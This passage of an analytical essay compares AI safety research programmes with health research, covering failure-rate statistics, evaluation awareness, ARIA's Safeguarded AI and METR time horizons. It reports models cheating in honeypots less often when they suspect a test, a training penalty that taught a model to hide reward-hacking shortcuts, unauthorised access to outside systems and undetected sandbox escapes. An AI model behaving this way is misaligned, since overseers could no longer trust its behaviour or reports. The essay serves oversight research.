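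(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

The table applies the rule to an invented product that people use 100 million times.

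| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures at that rate in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 1 |

The last row is the relevant one for a failure that could be catastrophic the first time it happens. At any scale, testers need three times as many trials as the model will have uses to be 95% confident that it will fail less than once on average over its working life.

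Running three million trials is feasible for short exchanges, but less feasible for tasks that take a model many hours. Making the trials resemble real use is harder than running them. Suppose a model always misbehaves when it has unsupervised access to a bank's payment system, never misbehaves otherwise, and gets such access once in a million uses. Its real failure rate is one in a million, but tests that never offer such access will find no failures, however many trials they include. Repeating a few scenarios many times has a similar weakness to recruiting many women from one clinic, since each extra trial adds less information than the formula assumes.

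Anthropic's searches of its own records illustrate how much an incident rate depends on which trials are counted. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems, or one in 47,000. Anthropic later found a fourth case in relevant transcripts that the scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, making the rate one in 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, although they count almost the same incidents.

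All four cases came from evaluations built by one partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably offered no similar opportunity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%) of the UK AISI test, where staff had deliberately enabled internet access. That figure covers one model and a broader class of behaviour, so it isn't directly comparable. Still, a research team that needed a low failure rate for a milestone could get one by choosing which transcripts to count in the denominator.

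The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ n. For this reason, UK AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds, even after refining its monitor several times and checking it against examples that staff found by hand.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, more directly makes trials less like real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of test cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. If the model seldom considers this in ordinary use, then three million trials without a failure put a bound on how often it fails when it suspects a test, but not on how often it fails in ordinary use.

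The 96% figure doesn't measure how much the suspicion changed what the model did. A model can wonder whether it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would, which is what Anthropic asks of Claude. Some evidence suggests that Mythos 5.2 falls short of this. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, on transcripts from its own audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic judged test awareness to have shaped a real choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the effect made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

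*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model. In a honeypot, a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and its author calls the findings tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a separate programming task with exploitable flaws.

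This result is awkward for a funder who pays by milestone. A team whose contract required it to halve that cheating rate could cut it by 79% by adding a sentence to the prompt, without changing the model. This could also happen unintentionally, because any revision that made the test look more like a test might have the same effect. Changing supplier may not help. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

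Evaluators have no standard way to correct a test score for a model's belief that it is being tested. That belief may make the model behave better, but it can also lead it to do harm that it might otherwise avoid. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated, when in the original incident they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of failure even if the model thought it was in a simulation. This is sound advice for finding faults, but an endpoint must also make good results informative. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

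Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument for safety on separate claims rather than a single test score. Two of these claims are that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that its safeguards would probably catch certain kinds of misbehaviour. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Such an argument can inform a decision about releasing a model, but it doesn't give a programme director a rate to reduce, and experts disagree about how much to rely on its parts.

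### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

A model may write down an intention to cheat before it acts, so its written reasoning might seem to offer a better measure than its behaviour. A programme could then set a milestone for reducing such statements. In Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report that a training run accidentally pushed in this direction. A penalty for reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score without properly doing the task, reached the model's written reasoning.

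The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not feed into any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so anyone who tracked only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking was declining. But the solution features that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

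If the 26% reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it was taking 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones had roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the training process, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the change.

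As in the arrhythmia trial, the surrogate improved while the outcome got worse, and Google found out because it also examined the model's solutions. Training on a measure can also teach a model to conceal whatever the measure detects, a problem that heart drugs don't have. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A directed programme could adopt the same rule and use reasoning only as a check, but tying money to a milestone would tempt teams to choose whichever training method made the reasoning look cleanest.

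### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testers may not have to wait for a rare failure to occur to estimate its risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted behaviour, even when the chance is tiny. For a specified response, researchers can calculate this chance from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word. The highest probability in the sample grows in a regular way as the number of queries increases, so researchers can extrapolate to many more queries than they have tested.

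In a simplified, invented example, the riskiest of 1,000 queries produces dangerous instructions once in 100,000 attempts, and the riskiest of 10,000 queries does so once in 10,000 attempts. If each tenfold increase in queries keeps raising that probability tenfold, the riskiest of 10 million queries will produce the instructions once in ten attempts. A developer could forecast this from a test of 10,000 queries in which the model never gave the instructions. Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, for harms that included help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions.

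Testers can also look for failures where they are most likely. They might make risky inputs a thousand times more common than in real use and count each failure as a thousandth of a failure. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* found that this technique, called importance sampling, beat plain random testing on small language models. It works only if testers know how common the risky inputs are in real use.

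Developers can check a forecast against what happens after they release the model, which they cannot do with most AI safety surrogates. For a harm that a grader can recognise in a single response, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, a programme could reasonably use a forecast rate as an endpoint and check it later against records of use. Forecasts are much less helpful for a model that behaves well until it has the means to escape control. The sample contains no trend to extrapolate if none of its queries offers that opportunity, and a model that recognises the test may act more cautiously than it would in use, which would distort the forecast.

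### Counting the harms that do occur

The other reply is to count the smaller harms that AI systems now cause. California's SB 53 already requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will require them to do so within 72 hours once it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Incident reports describe events outside the laboratory, so they are less artificial than tests.

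The legal threshold is high, however. California's definition covers deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model or from stolen model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Mythos 5's fake accounts would probably not qualify, because the deception was aimed at an outside software maintainer and AISI says that it caused no real-world harm. If so, a count of qualifying incidents would leave out one of the most serious incidents of 2026 and would be a poor guide to whether models are getting safer.

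A lower threshold would bring in more cases, and a programme would need many. By the same calculation as for stillbirths, it would need about 47 incidents in the comparison period and 23 or 24 afterwards, over the same amount of use, to detect a halving of the rate with 80% power. At four incidents a year, the comparison period alone would last nearly 12 years. Because use is growing, the programme would also have to know how often people used each model, and in what settings, to turn a count into a rate.

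The number of reported incidents also depends on detection. Better monitoring would raise it, just as better registration can raise a stillbirth rate, and weaker monitoring would lower it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one of their tests, models tried to break out of a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. A programme could use either figure as its endpoint, but a team could improve the 16%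 figure by training the model to refuse more often, even if escapes became no easier to catch.

Incident counts work best for programmes that aim to reduce the incidents themselves. A programme to stop AI agents from breaking into outside systems could count break-ins, if it fixed the definition, denominator and monitoring in advance. Using the same count to judge progress against catastrophe would again mean trusting a surrogate that nobody has been able to check. Training that eliminated clumsy break-ins would lower the count but might have no effect on a model that waited for a better opportunity.

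## Goals that go out of date while the programme runs

A three-year programme needs a goal that will still make sense in its final year. This is harder for AI safety than for stillbirth, because AI models will change during the programme and may end up with very different abilities from those its director had in mind. The clearest example so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In about two years, ARIA has dropped one of the programme's three technical areas, cancelled the second phase of another, changed the director and rewritten the goal.

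### What Safeguarded AI set out to show

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by davidad, published the programme's thesis in February 2024. He started from the problem that a clean evaluation gives little confidence that users won't find a danger the testers missed. In ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), he said he wanted the kind of assurance people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

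His answer was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps another AI within agreed limits. ARIA described how this might work for something like an electricity grid. Experts write a mathematical model of the grid with help from AI, then write a safety specification, such as an upper limit on the probability that the AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. Frontier models train the controller and search for a proof that it stays within the limit, and a simple program checks the proof. People would have to trust the checker, the model of the grid and the specification, but not the AI that found the proof.

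The programme had three technical areas. Scaffolding would supply the modelling language and the proof checker. Machine Learning would adapt frontier models to write the mathematical models, find the proofs and train the controllers. Applications would use a gatekeeper in a real industry, and the programme aimed to end with a demonstration in at least one field where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

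Dalrymple also had a political aim. In his thesis, he assumed that experts expected a safe route of this kind to take about 30 years of research and yield 3% of the profit of unconstrained AI. If the programme changed those expectations to 13 years and 6%, rival powers could, according to a simple game-theory model, rationally agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with safety guarantees.

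### The changes of plan

ARIA planned to give one non-profit £18 million for Machine Learning, about 30% of the whole budget. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, but never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, showed the same thing. He now thought many of the abilities he was about to pay for would soon arrive in commercial models anyway.

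Shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues that he would probably choose no winner. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed. This is a point in favour of directed programmes, because an ordinary grant competition might well have continued and awarded someone the £18 million.

ARIA changed its applications work next. Nine teams had started on it by April 2025, according to University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA let them finish their first phase but cancelled the second, which would have paid for demonstrations in physical industries, and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped to show a way of offering powerful AI that was much less risky than an ordinary chatbot. But ARIA wrote that rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might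 not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can help with attacks as well as legitimate work. If anyone can use such a model directly, a gatekeeper protects only the organisations that choose to install one. Companies still hold back some versions of their models, so the hypothesis is not completely wrong, but ARIA could no longer base a programme on it.

In May 2026 ARIA published a new thesis by the new director, Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began. Dalrymple became an adviser. ARIA also gave up on the political aim, because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It moved the £18 million into the first area, now called Tooling, and gave the programme until the end of 2027.

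ARIA then invited teams to build important pieces of software and prove them secure. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, and £2 million to £3 million for a separate team to attack what they build. ARIA has since chosen eight projects, for £22 million in total. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Teams work in eight-week sprints. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA's essay about the call, presents these sprints as a way to keep resetting the teams' ambition.

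These changes meant that several teams had written proposals for an award that nobody won, and that the application teams lost the next stage of funding they had been working towards. One application team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains. HASH is still developing its tools with industrial partners, and ARIA has said it may extend a few of the best projects.

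### Why the verification tools survived

The Tooling area is about formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. It survived because its usefulness did not depend on AI staying weak. A better model finds more proofs, while the checker applies the same standard to all of them. Demand has also grown because, according to ARIA's new thesis, AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. Dalrymple adds that a proof checker would be much harder for a model to cheat than an ordinary software test. A proof has to cover every case, so code can't pass by exploiting the cases that a set of tests leaves out.

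However, the new programme does less for AI safety in the narrow sense. A proof that a firewall admits only authorised traffic makes the firewall safer, but it is no evidence about whether the model that wrote the code would deceive its users. The proof also shows only that the code meets its specification, which people still have to check. The new thesis lists as an open question whether frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". Dalrymple had intended the gatekeeper to make the world safer even if some frontier models did not remain steerable.

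The standard for success has changed too. The 2024 thesis committed the programme to demonstrating a gatekeeper at work in a valuable industry. In the 2026 thesis, the goal is to produce credible examples of verified systems, starting with cybersecurity, and a toolkit that makes them possible. Safeguarded AI could meet the second standard while missing the first. Unless a funder agrees beforehand how it may revise milestones, outsiders will find it hard to tell a sensible change from an unacknowledged lowering of the standard.

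### Three years at METR's doubling rate

Dalrymple could see that his plan was out of date partly because METR tracks a single number over time. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for the chance p that a model completes a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though it will usually finish much faster than the person.

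*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of 2 to the power m ÷ 3.6 in m months. The table applies this rate to the calendars of ARIA and Wellcome Leap, and compares it with the doubling time of about seven months in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

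| Period | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One of ARIA's eight-week sprints | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Leap's 75 days from abstract deadline to decision | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Six months between meetings of Leap's lead researchers | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| One year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| A three-year programme | 1,000 times | 35 times |

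Suppose a team starts with a method for monitoring models during tasks that take a person an hour. By the end of the programme, models would be able to do tasks that take a person most of a week at the slower rate, or 1,000 hours (about six months of full-time work) at the faster rate. The team could meet every milestone on the models it started with and still have a method that nobody had tried on the models then in use.

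Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR changed the tasks in between, adding some that take people far longer. Taken at face value, they imply one doubling every 4.2 months over 20 months, or about sevenfold growth a year and 380-fold in three years. That is a little slower than the latest estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, which would have brought the horizon to about 47 hours.

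There are other reasons not to take the thousandfold figure too literally. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay about an earlier METR update, reports the same tenfold annual pace but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold increases also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

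The length of METR's time horizon is less certain than its growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a small error for a funder, because horizons grow by that factor in about four months at the growth rate METR estimates.

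Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a more serious objection by comparing projections based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes internally. If both grew at METR's rate, real work would be only about 18 months behind the projections, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon is also growing much more slowly. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that models do worse on messy ones. This is a good reason to doubt that a model will do six months of a researcher's work by 2029. It is less reassuring for a programme director, whose goals would be at risk of going out of date even at the seven-month rate.

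### How a benchmark expires

A programme also needs tests that can still distinguish between models when it ends. *Humanity's Last Exam*, which Phan and colleagues published in January 2025, is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. The best model in the paper scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with access to tools. Although the test conditions differed, most of the room for improvement on the benchmark had gone within 22 months, well before a three-year programme would end.

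The remaining 26 points may not all be attainable. If 10% of the official answers were wrong (an invented figure), a flawless model would score about 90%, and a gap between models scoring 86% and 89% could partly reflect how often each gave the same wrong answers as the examiners. The exam's makers have since released a refined version with 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October. The new version delays the point at which the exam goes out of date, but subtracting a score on the old version from a score on the new one doesn't measure progress.

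METR has had the same problem. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, testers need many tasks that it fails. As models began to pass nearly every task, the estimates came to depend on how METR fitted the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the statistical model lowered the time horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, and those of older systems by less. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

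The longer tasks in November's update have solved this for now. But three years at the current rate would multiply 27 hours by 1,000, giving about 13 years of full-time work. METR can't wait 13 years to see how long a person takes, so it would have to replace the measure rather than extend it.

New tests also take skilled people to write. In its update, METR asked models to design evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Good tests therefore still depend on a small number of human experts, while the models that outgrow those tests improve every few months. This makes it very hard to set a numerical milestone for the third year. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for the models of 2027, because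 benchmarks hard enough to challenge them did not exist when it was written. A director who chooses the test now risks paying for a result that no longer means much, but leaving the choice open gives the teams no firm target.

### Health targets move too

Health researchers also sometimes work on problems that change during the research. HIV, for example, mutates so quickly that many variants circulate at once. A vaccine regimen had given modest protection in a trial in Thailand, so researchers adapted it to the strain common in southern Africa and tested it on about 5,400 people in South Africa. They stopped vaccinations in early 2020, after 129 infections among people who received the vaccine and 123 among those on placebo.

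Malaria parasites evolve resistance to the drugs that kill them. Resistance to chloroquine, once the standard treatment, appeared in South-East Asia in the late 1950s and reached Africa about two decades later. Partial resistance to artemisinin, the basis of the treatments that replaced chloroquine, also appeared first in South-East Asia and has since emerged independently in parts of Africa.

For both diseases, researchers could keep measuring the same outcome after their methods went out of date. An HIV infection counts as one whatever the strain, and a death from resistant malaria is still a death from malaria. Because the outcome stayed the same, researchers could tell that the adapted vaccine had failed. A drug programme can keep its goal after losing its best candidate drug, whereas Safeguarded AI had to change its goal as well as its methods. Health agencies have also usually had years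 to respond to drug resistance.

Covid came closer to the pace of AI. Regulators authorised the first vaccines in December 2020, and the Omicron variant, which was much better at evading them, appeared less than a year later. In August 2022, American regulators authorised boosters matched to the latest Omicron variants without waiting for a trial of whether they prevented illness. They relied on antibody levels in people who had received a similar booster, and on tests of the new one in mice. So health regulators also used surrogates when the virus changed quickly enough. But they already had a large trial of the original vaccine, and hospitals could count later admissions to check whether the decision had been right.

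### Preparing for a disease nobody has seen

Vaccine researchers have another way to deal with a changing target, which is to aim for a capability instead of a product. The first authorised Covid vaccine took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international partnership that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, wants the world to be able to do the same in 100 days for a virus that nobody has yet identified.

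In 2021 it joined Wellcome Leap in a $60 million programme called R3, for RNA Readiness + Response. An RNA vaccine gives the body's cells genetic instructions to make a harmless piece of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. To switch to a new virus, manufacturers change the instructions and keep most of the process. R3 aims to make RNA products faster and cheaper to develop, and to support a network of factories that can make vaccines in a pandemic and other medicines in normal times.

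The response to Covid is some evidence that this approach works. Scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had already studied MERS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, and knew how to stabilise the protein that makes the best vaccine target. They gave the first volunteer a dose of their Covid vaccine about nine weeks after the virus's genetic sequence was published.

This is a better precedent for AI safety than stillbirth, because it assumes from the start that the threat will change. The surviving part of Safeguarded AI has a similar design, since the proof checker stays the same while the software and specifications vary. A safety programme could also set a target like this, such as building a monitor within 30 days of getting access to a model that none of its teams had seen. The monitor might have to catch 90% of planted sabotage attempts and wrongly flag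 no more than 1% of honest work. The target would stay the same for each new model, though the teams would need harder sabotage attempts as models improved.

One difficulty is how fast AI advances. At the current rate estimated by METR, AI time horizons would grow nearly eightfold in the 326 days that the first Covid vaccine took, and would almost double in the 100 days that CEPI is aiming for. A new virus can also mutate during a response, but it does not gain new kinds of ability nearly as fast.

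Preparedness also depends on the next threat resembling a known one. CEPI can prepare because most dangerous viruses belong to a limited number of families, and work on one member often helps with another, as work on MERS helped with Covid. New AI models resemble their predecessors in design, but their behaviour can change abruptly. In the small honeypot experiment on Claude, for example, mentioning a benchmark barely affected Fable 5.1 but sharply reduced cheating by its successor. Anyone preparing on the basis of the earlier model would have had a poor idea of what to expect from the later one.

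AI companies can also use safety research to build more capable models, whereas a virus cannot use vaccine research. Dalrymple hopes and expects that companies will train models on ARIA's open-source tools, which would make the models better at proofs and the tools more valuable. That may be a good result for proof checking, but training on a set of planted sabotage attempts would be much worse, because the model might learn to recognise the test.

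The biggest difference is in testing what the rapid response produces. However quickly scientists design a vaccine, they can still test it on people before millions receive it. In Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine trial of about 43,000 people, 162 of the 170 cases of the disease were in the placebo group. R3 has not yet faced a pandemic, but if one comes, researchers will be able to run a similar trial on whatever it helps produce. By contrast, a safety team that built its monitor in 30 days could count only the sabotage attempts it had planted itself.

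## Research on models that private companies control

A safety team with 30 days to build a monitor for a new model first needs the owning company's permission to study it. Health researchers also depend on companies, especially for new drugs, but they can draw on data, patients and legal powers that their own programme does not have to pay for or negotiate over, and AI safety researchers have far fewer such resources.

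### What a health programme can borrow

Biologists share the structures of proteins through the Protein Data Bank, which began in 1971 with seven structures and now holds more than 200,000. Anyone can download them free, and most journals require researchers to deposit new structures before publication. By a common estimate, working out one structure costs about $100,000, so a programme that needs 300 existing structures saves about $30 million, more than half the budget of a typical Wellcome Leap programme.

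Biobanks save time as well as money. UK Biobank recruited half a million people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010, stored their blood and genetic data, and has followed their health records ever since. No three-year programme could collect that much follow-up itself, but approved researchers anywhere can use UK Biobank's for a fee. However, UK Biobank recruited nobody under 40, so it is little help with stillbirth, and Leap had to pay In Utero's teams to gather data from pregnant women.

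Trial registries show funders who is already testing a treatment, so they can avoid repeating work. Each entry also names the endpoint in advance, which prevents some kinds of self-deception because a team can't quietly switch to whichever outcome looks best. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not registered before the first patient enrolled.

A funder who works through hospital networks doesn't have to recruit doctors and patients from scratch. In 2020, British researchers ran the RECOVERY trial of Covid treatments through research staff already working in more than 170 hospitals. Within about 100 days, they showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

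Regulators also collect evidence that no charity could force a company to hand over. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration its trial results, including the unfavourable ones. The agency can reanalyse the data, inspect the hospitals that ran the trials and order more studies after approval. When its advisers considered the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, they could compare the favourable trial with the unfavourable one because Biogen had to submit both.

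AI safety researchers share benchmarks, code and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but a charity's research teams can't use that power.

### Six kinds of access

Access to a model ranges from typing questions into it to watching it work inside the company that built it. The table lists the main kinds of access and the research that needs each.

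| Access | What researchers can do | Safety research that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send inputs and read the outputs | Tests of what the model can do; searches for inputs that get round its safeguards |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Tests of whether safeguards survive retraining |
| Internal activations | Record the numbers the model computes as it works | Interpretability, including detectors for deception |
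| Weights | Copy, alter and run the model without the company | Experiments that change the model's inner workings; exact repeats of earlier work |
| Training data and records | See what the model learned from and how it changed | Tracing where a behaviour came from; checking whether the model had already seen a test |
| Use inside the company | Watch models do real work under the company's own safeguards | Incident rates; tests of internal monitoring |

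Someone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model and record its activations. They still can't see the training data, which the makers of open-weight models often keep private, or how a company uses its models internally.

Researchers can do a good deal of work through queries alone. The small honeypot experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, for example, needed only queries. But a company can limit what queries reveal. The method Jones, Tong and colleagues developed to forecast rare failures uses the probability that the model assigns to each successive word, which a company may choose not to supply. Safeguards also complicate this research. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, so anyone who queries Fable is testing the model and its safeguards together.

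Researchers can answer some questions by fine-tuning a model that they can't answer by querying it. Suppose a model gives useless answers about making a nerve agent. It may lack the knowledge or have been trained to withhold it. Researchers can find out which by training the model to be harmful and seeing whether the ability comes back easily. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists several other such questions. One is when training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave in unrelated ways, and whether ordinary commercial fine-tuning could do this by accident. Another is whether a model that has separately learned planning, tool use and some specialist knowledge can combine them into dangerous behaviour that nobody showed it.

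Access to activations matters when a model's words don't reliably show what it is doing. For example, Anthropic relied partly on Mythos 5.2's internal states to judge how often awareness of being tested had influenced it. An outsider who could only query the model could count how often it mentioned a test, but could not look for suspicions it left unmentioned.

Only the companies can see the last two kinds of evidence unless they choose to share them. Because Google had records of the training run, it learned that a penalty had taught a model to hide its shortcuts. Anthropic could search for incidents because it had the transcripts.

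A directed programme may need several kinds of access at once. A team building a lie detector would want to train some models to deceive, look for a pattern in their activations, alter the weights to check whether the pattern matters, and try the detector on real work inside a company. If the team could only query the model, it could do little more than ask questions and judge the answers.

### Access in late 2026

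In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability, as Epoch AI recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Most outside researchers therefore could not even query a model of that class for about two months.

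The restriction was defensible because it gave defenders time to fix flaws before attackers could find them. But it shows a problem that health research seldom has in this form. As a model becomes more dangerous, the case for independent study and the case for restricting access both get stronger. Microbiologists deal with a similar conflict by studying dangerous viruses in secure laboratories, many of them run by governments or universities, but frontier models have so far stayed mainly on systems that their developers control.

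Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). According to Axios, many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

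Drug companies also have secret products, but an experimental drug does nothing until someone takes it, and a company needs a regulator's agreement before giving it to people. An AI company can use an unreleased model to work on its own systems, so the model could do harm before any outside researcher knows it exists.

Open-weight models are the obvious substitute for models that private companies control. The best of them are some months behind the best public models, and further behind the unreleased ones. If open-weight models were six months behind the public ones, and the unreleased models were another six months ahead, then at METR's current doubling rate an open-weight model's time horizon would be about a third of the best public model's and a tenth of the best unreleased model's. These gaps are invented, because nobody outside the companies can measure how far ahead the unreleased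 models are.

How much the lag matters depends on the research question. Open-weight models are good enough for studying behaviour they already show, and Neo Research found that two Chinese ones can recognise safety tests. A company can change or withdraw its private model during a programme, but a downloaded copy of an open-weight model stays the same, so a second team can repeat the first team's experiment exactly. Open-weight models are least useful for studying abilities that have only just appeared at the frontier.

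Outside researchers can sometimes negotiate access to AI companies' systems. In 2026 OpenAI gave two researchers, one from METR and one from the safety non-profit Redwood Research, three weeks of deep access to its systems for monitoring internal AI agents. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the company also brought in Redwood, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

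Two people for three weeks is six person-weeks of access. If a directed programme had 12 teams, and each needed similar access for two people for three years, it would need more than 600 times as much. The access would also have to continue after a team found something embarrassing.

### Compute, credits and a $160 million grant

Governments have tried to narrow the gap by giving researchers computing power. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in 2024, and Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with more than 5,000 AI chips, in 2025. These resources let academics run and retrain large open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered approved researchers free credits for querying their models, which saves money but does not let researchers examine the models' inner workings.

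Thinking Machines Lab, a company that makes open-weight models, offers safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its fine-tuning service. With these credits, a small team can get the second kind of access without buying or running the hardware. But the credits are for work on open-weight models, so they don't reduce the lag.

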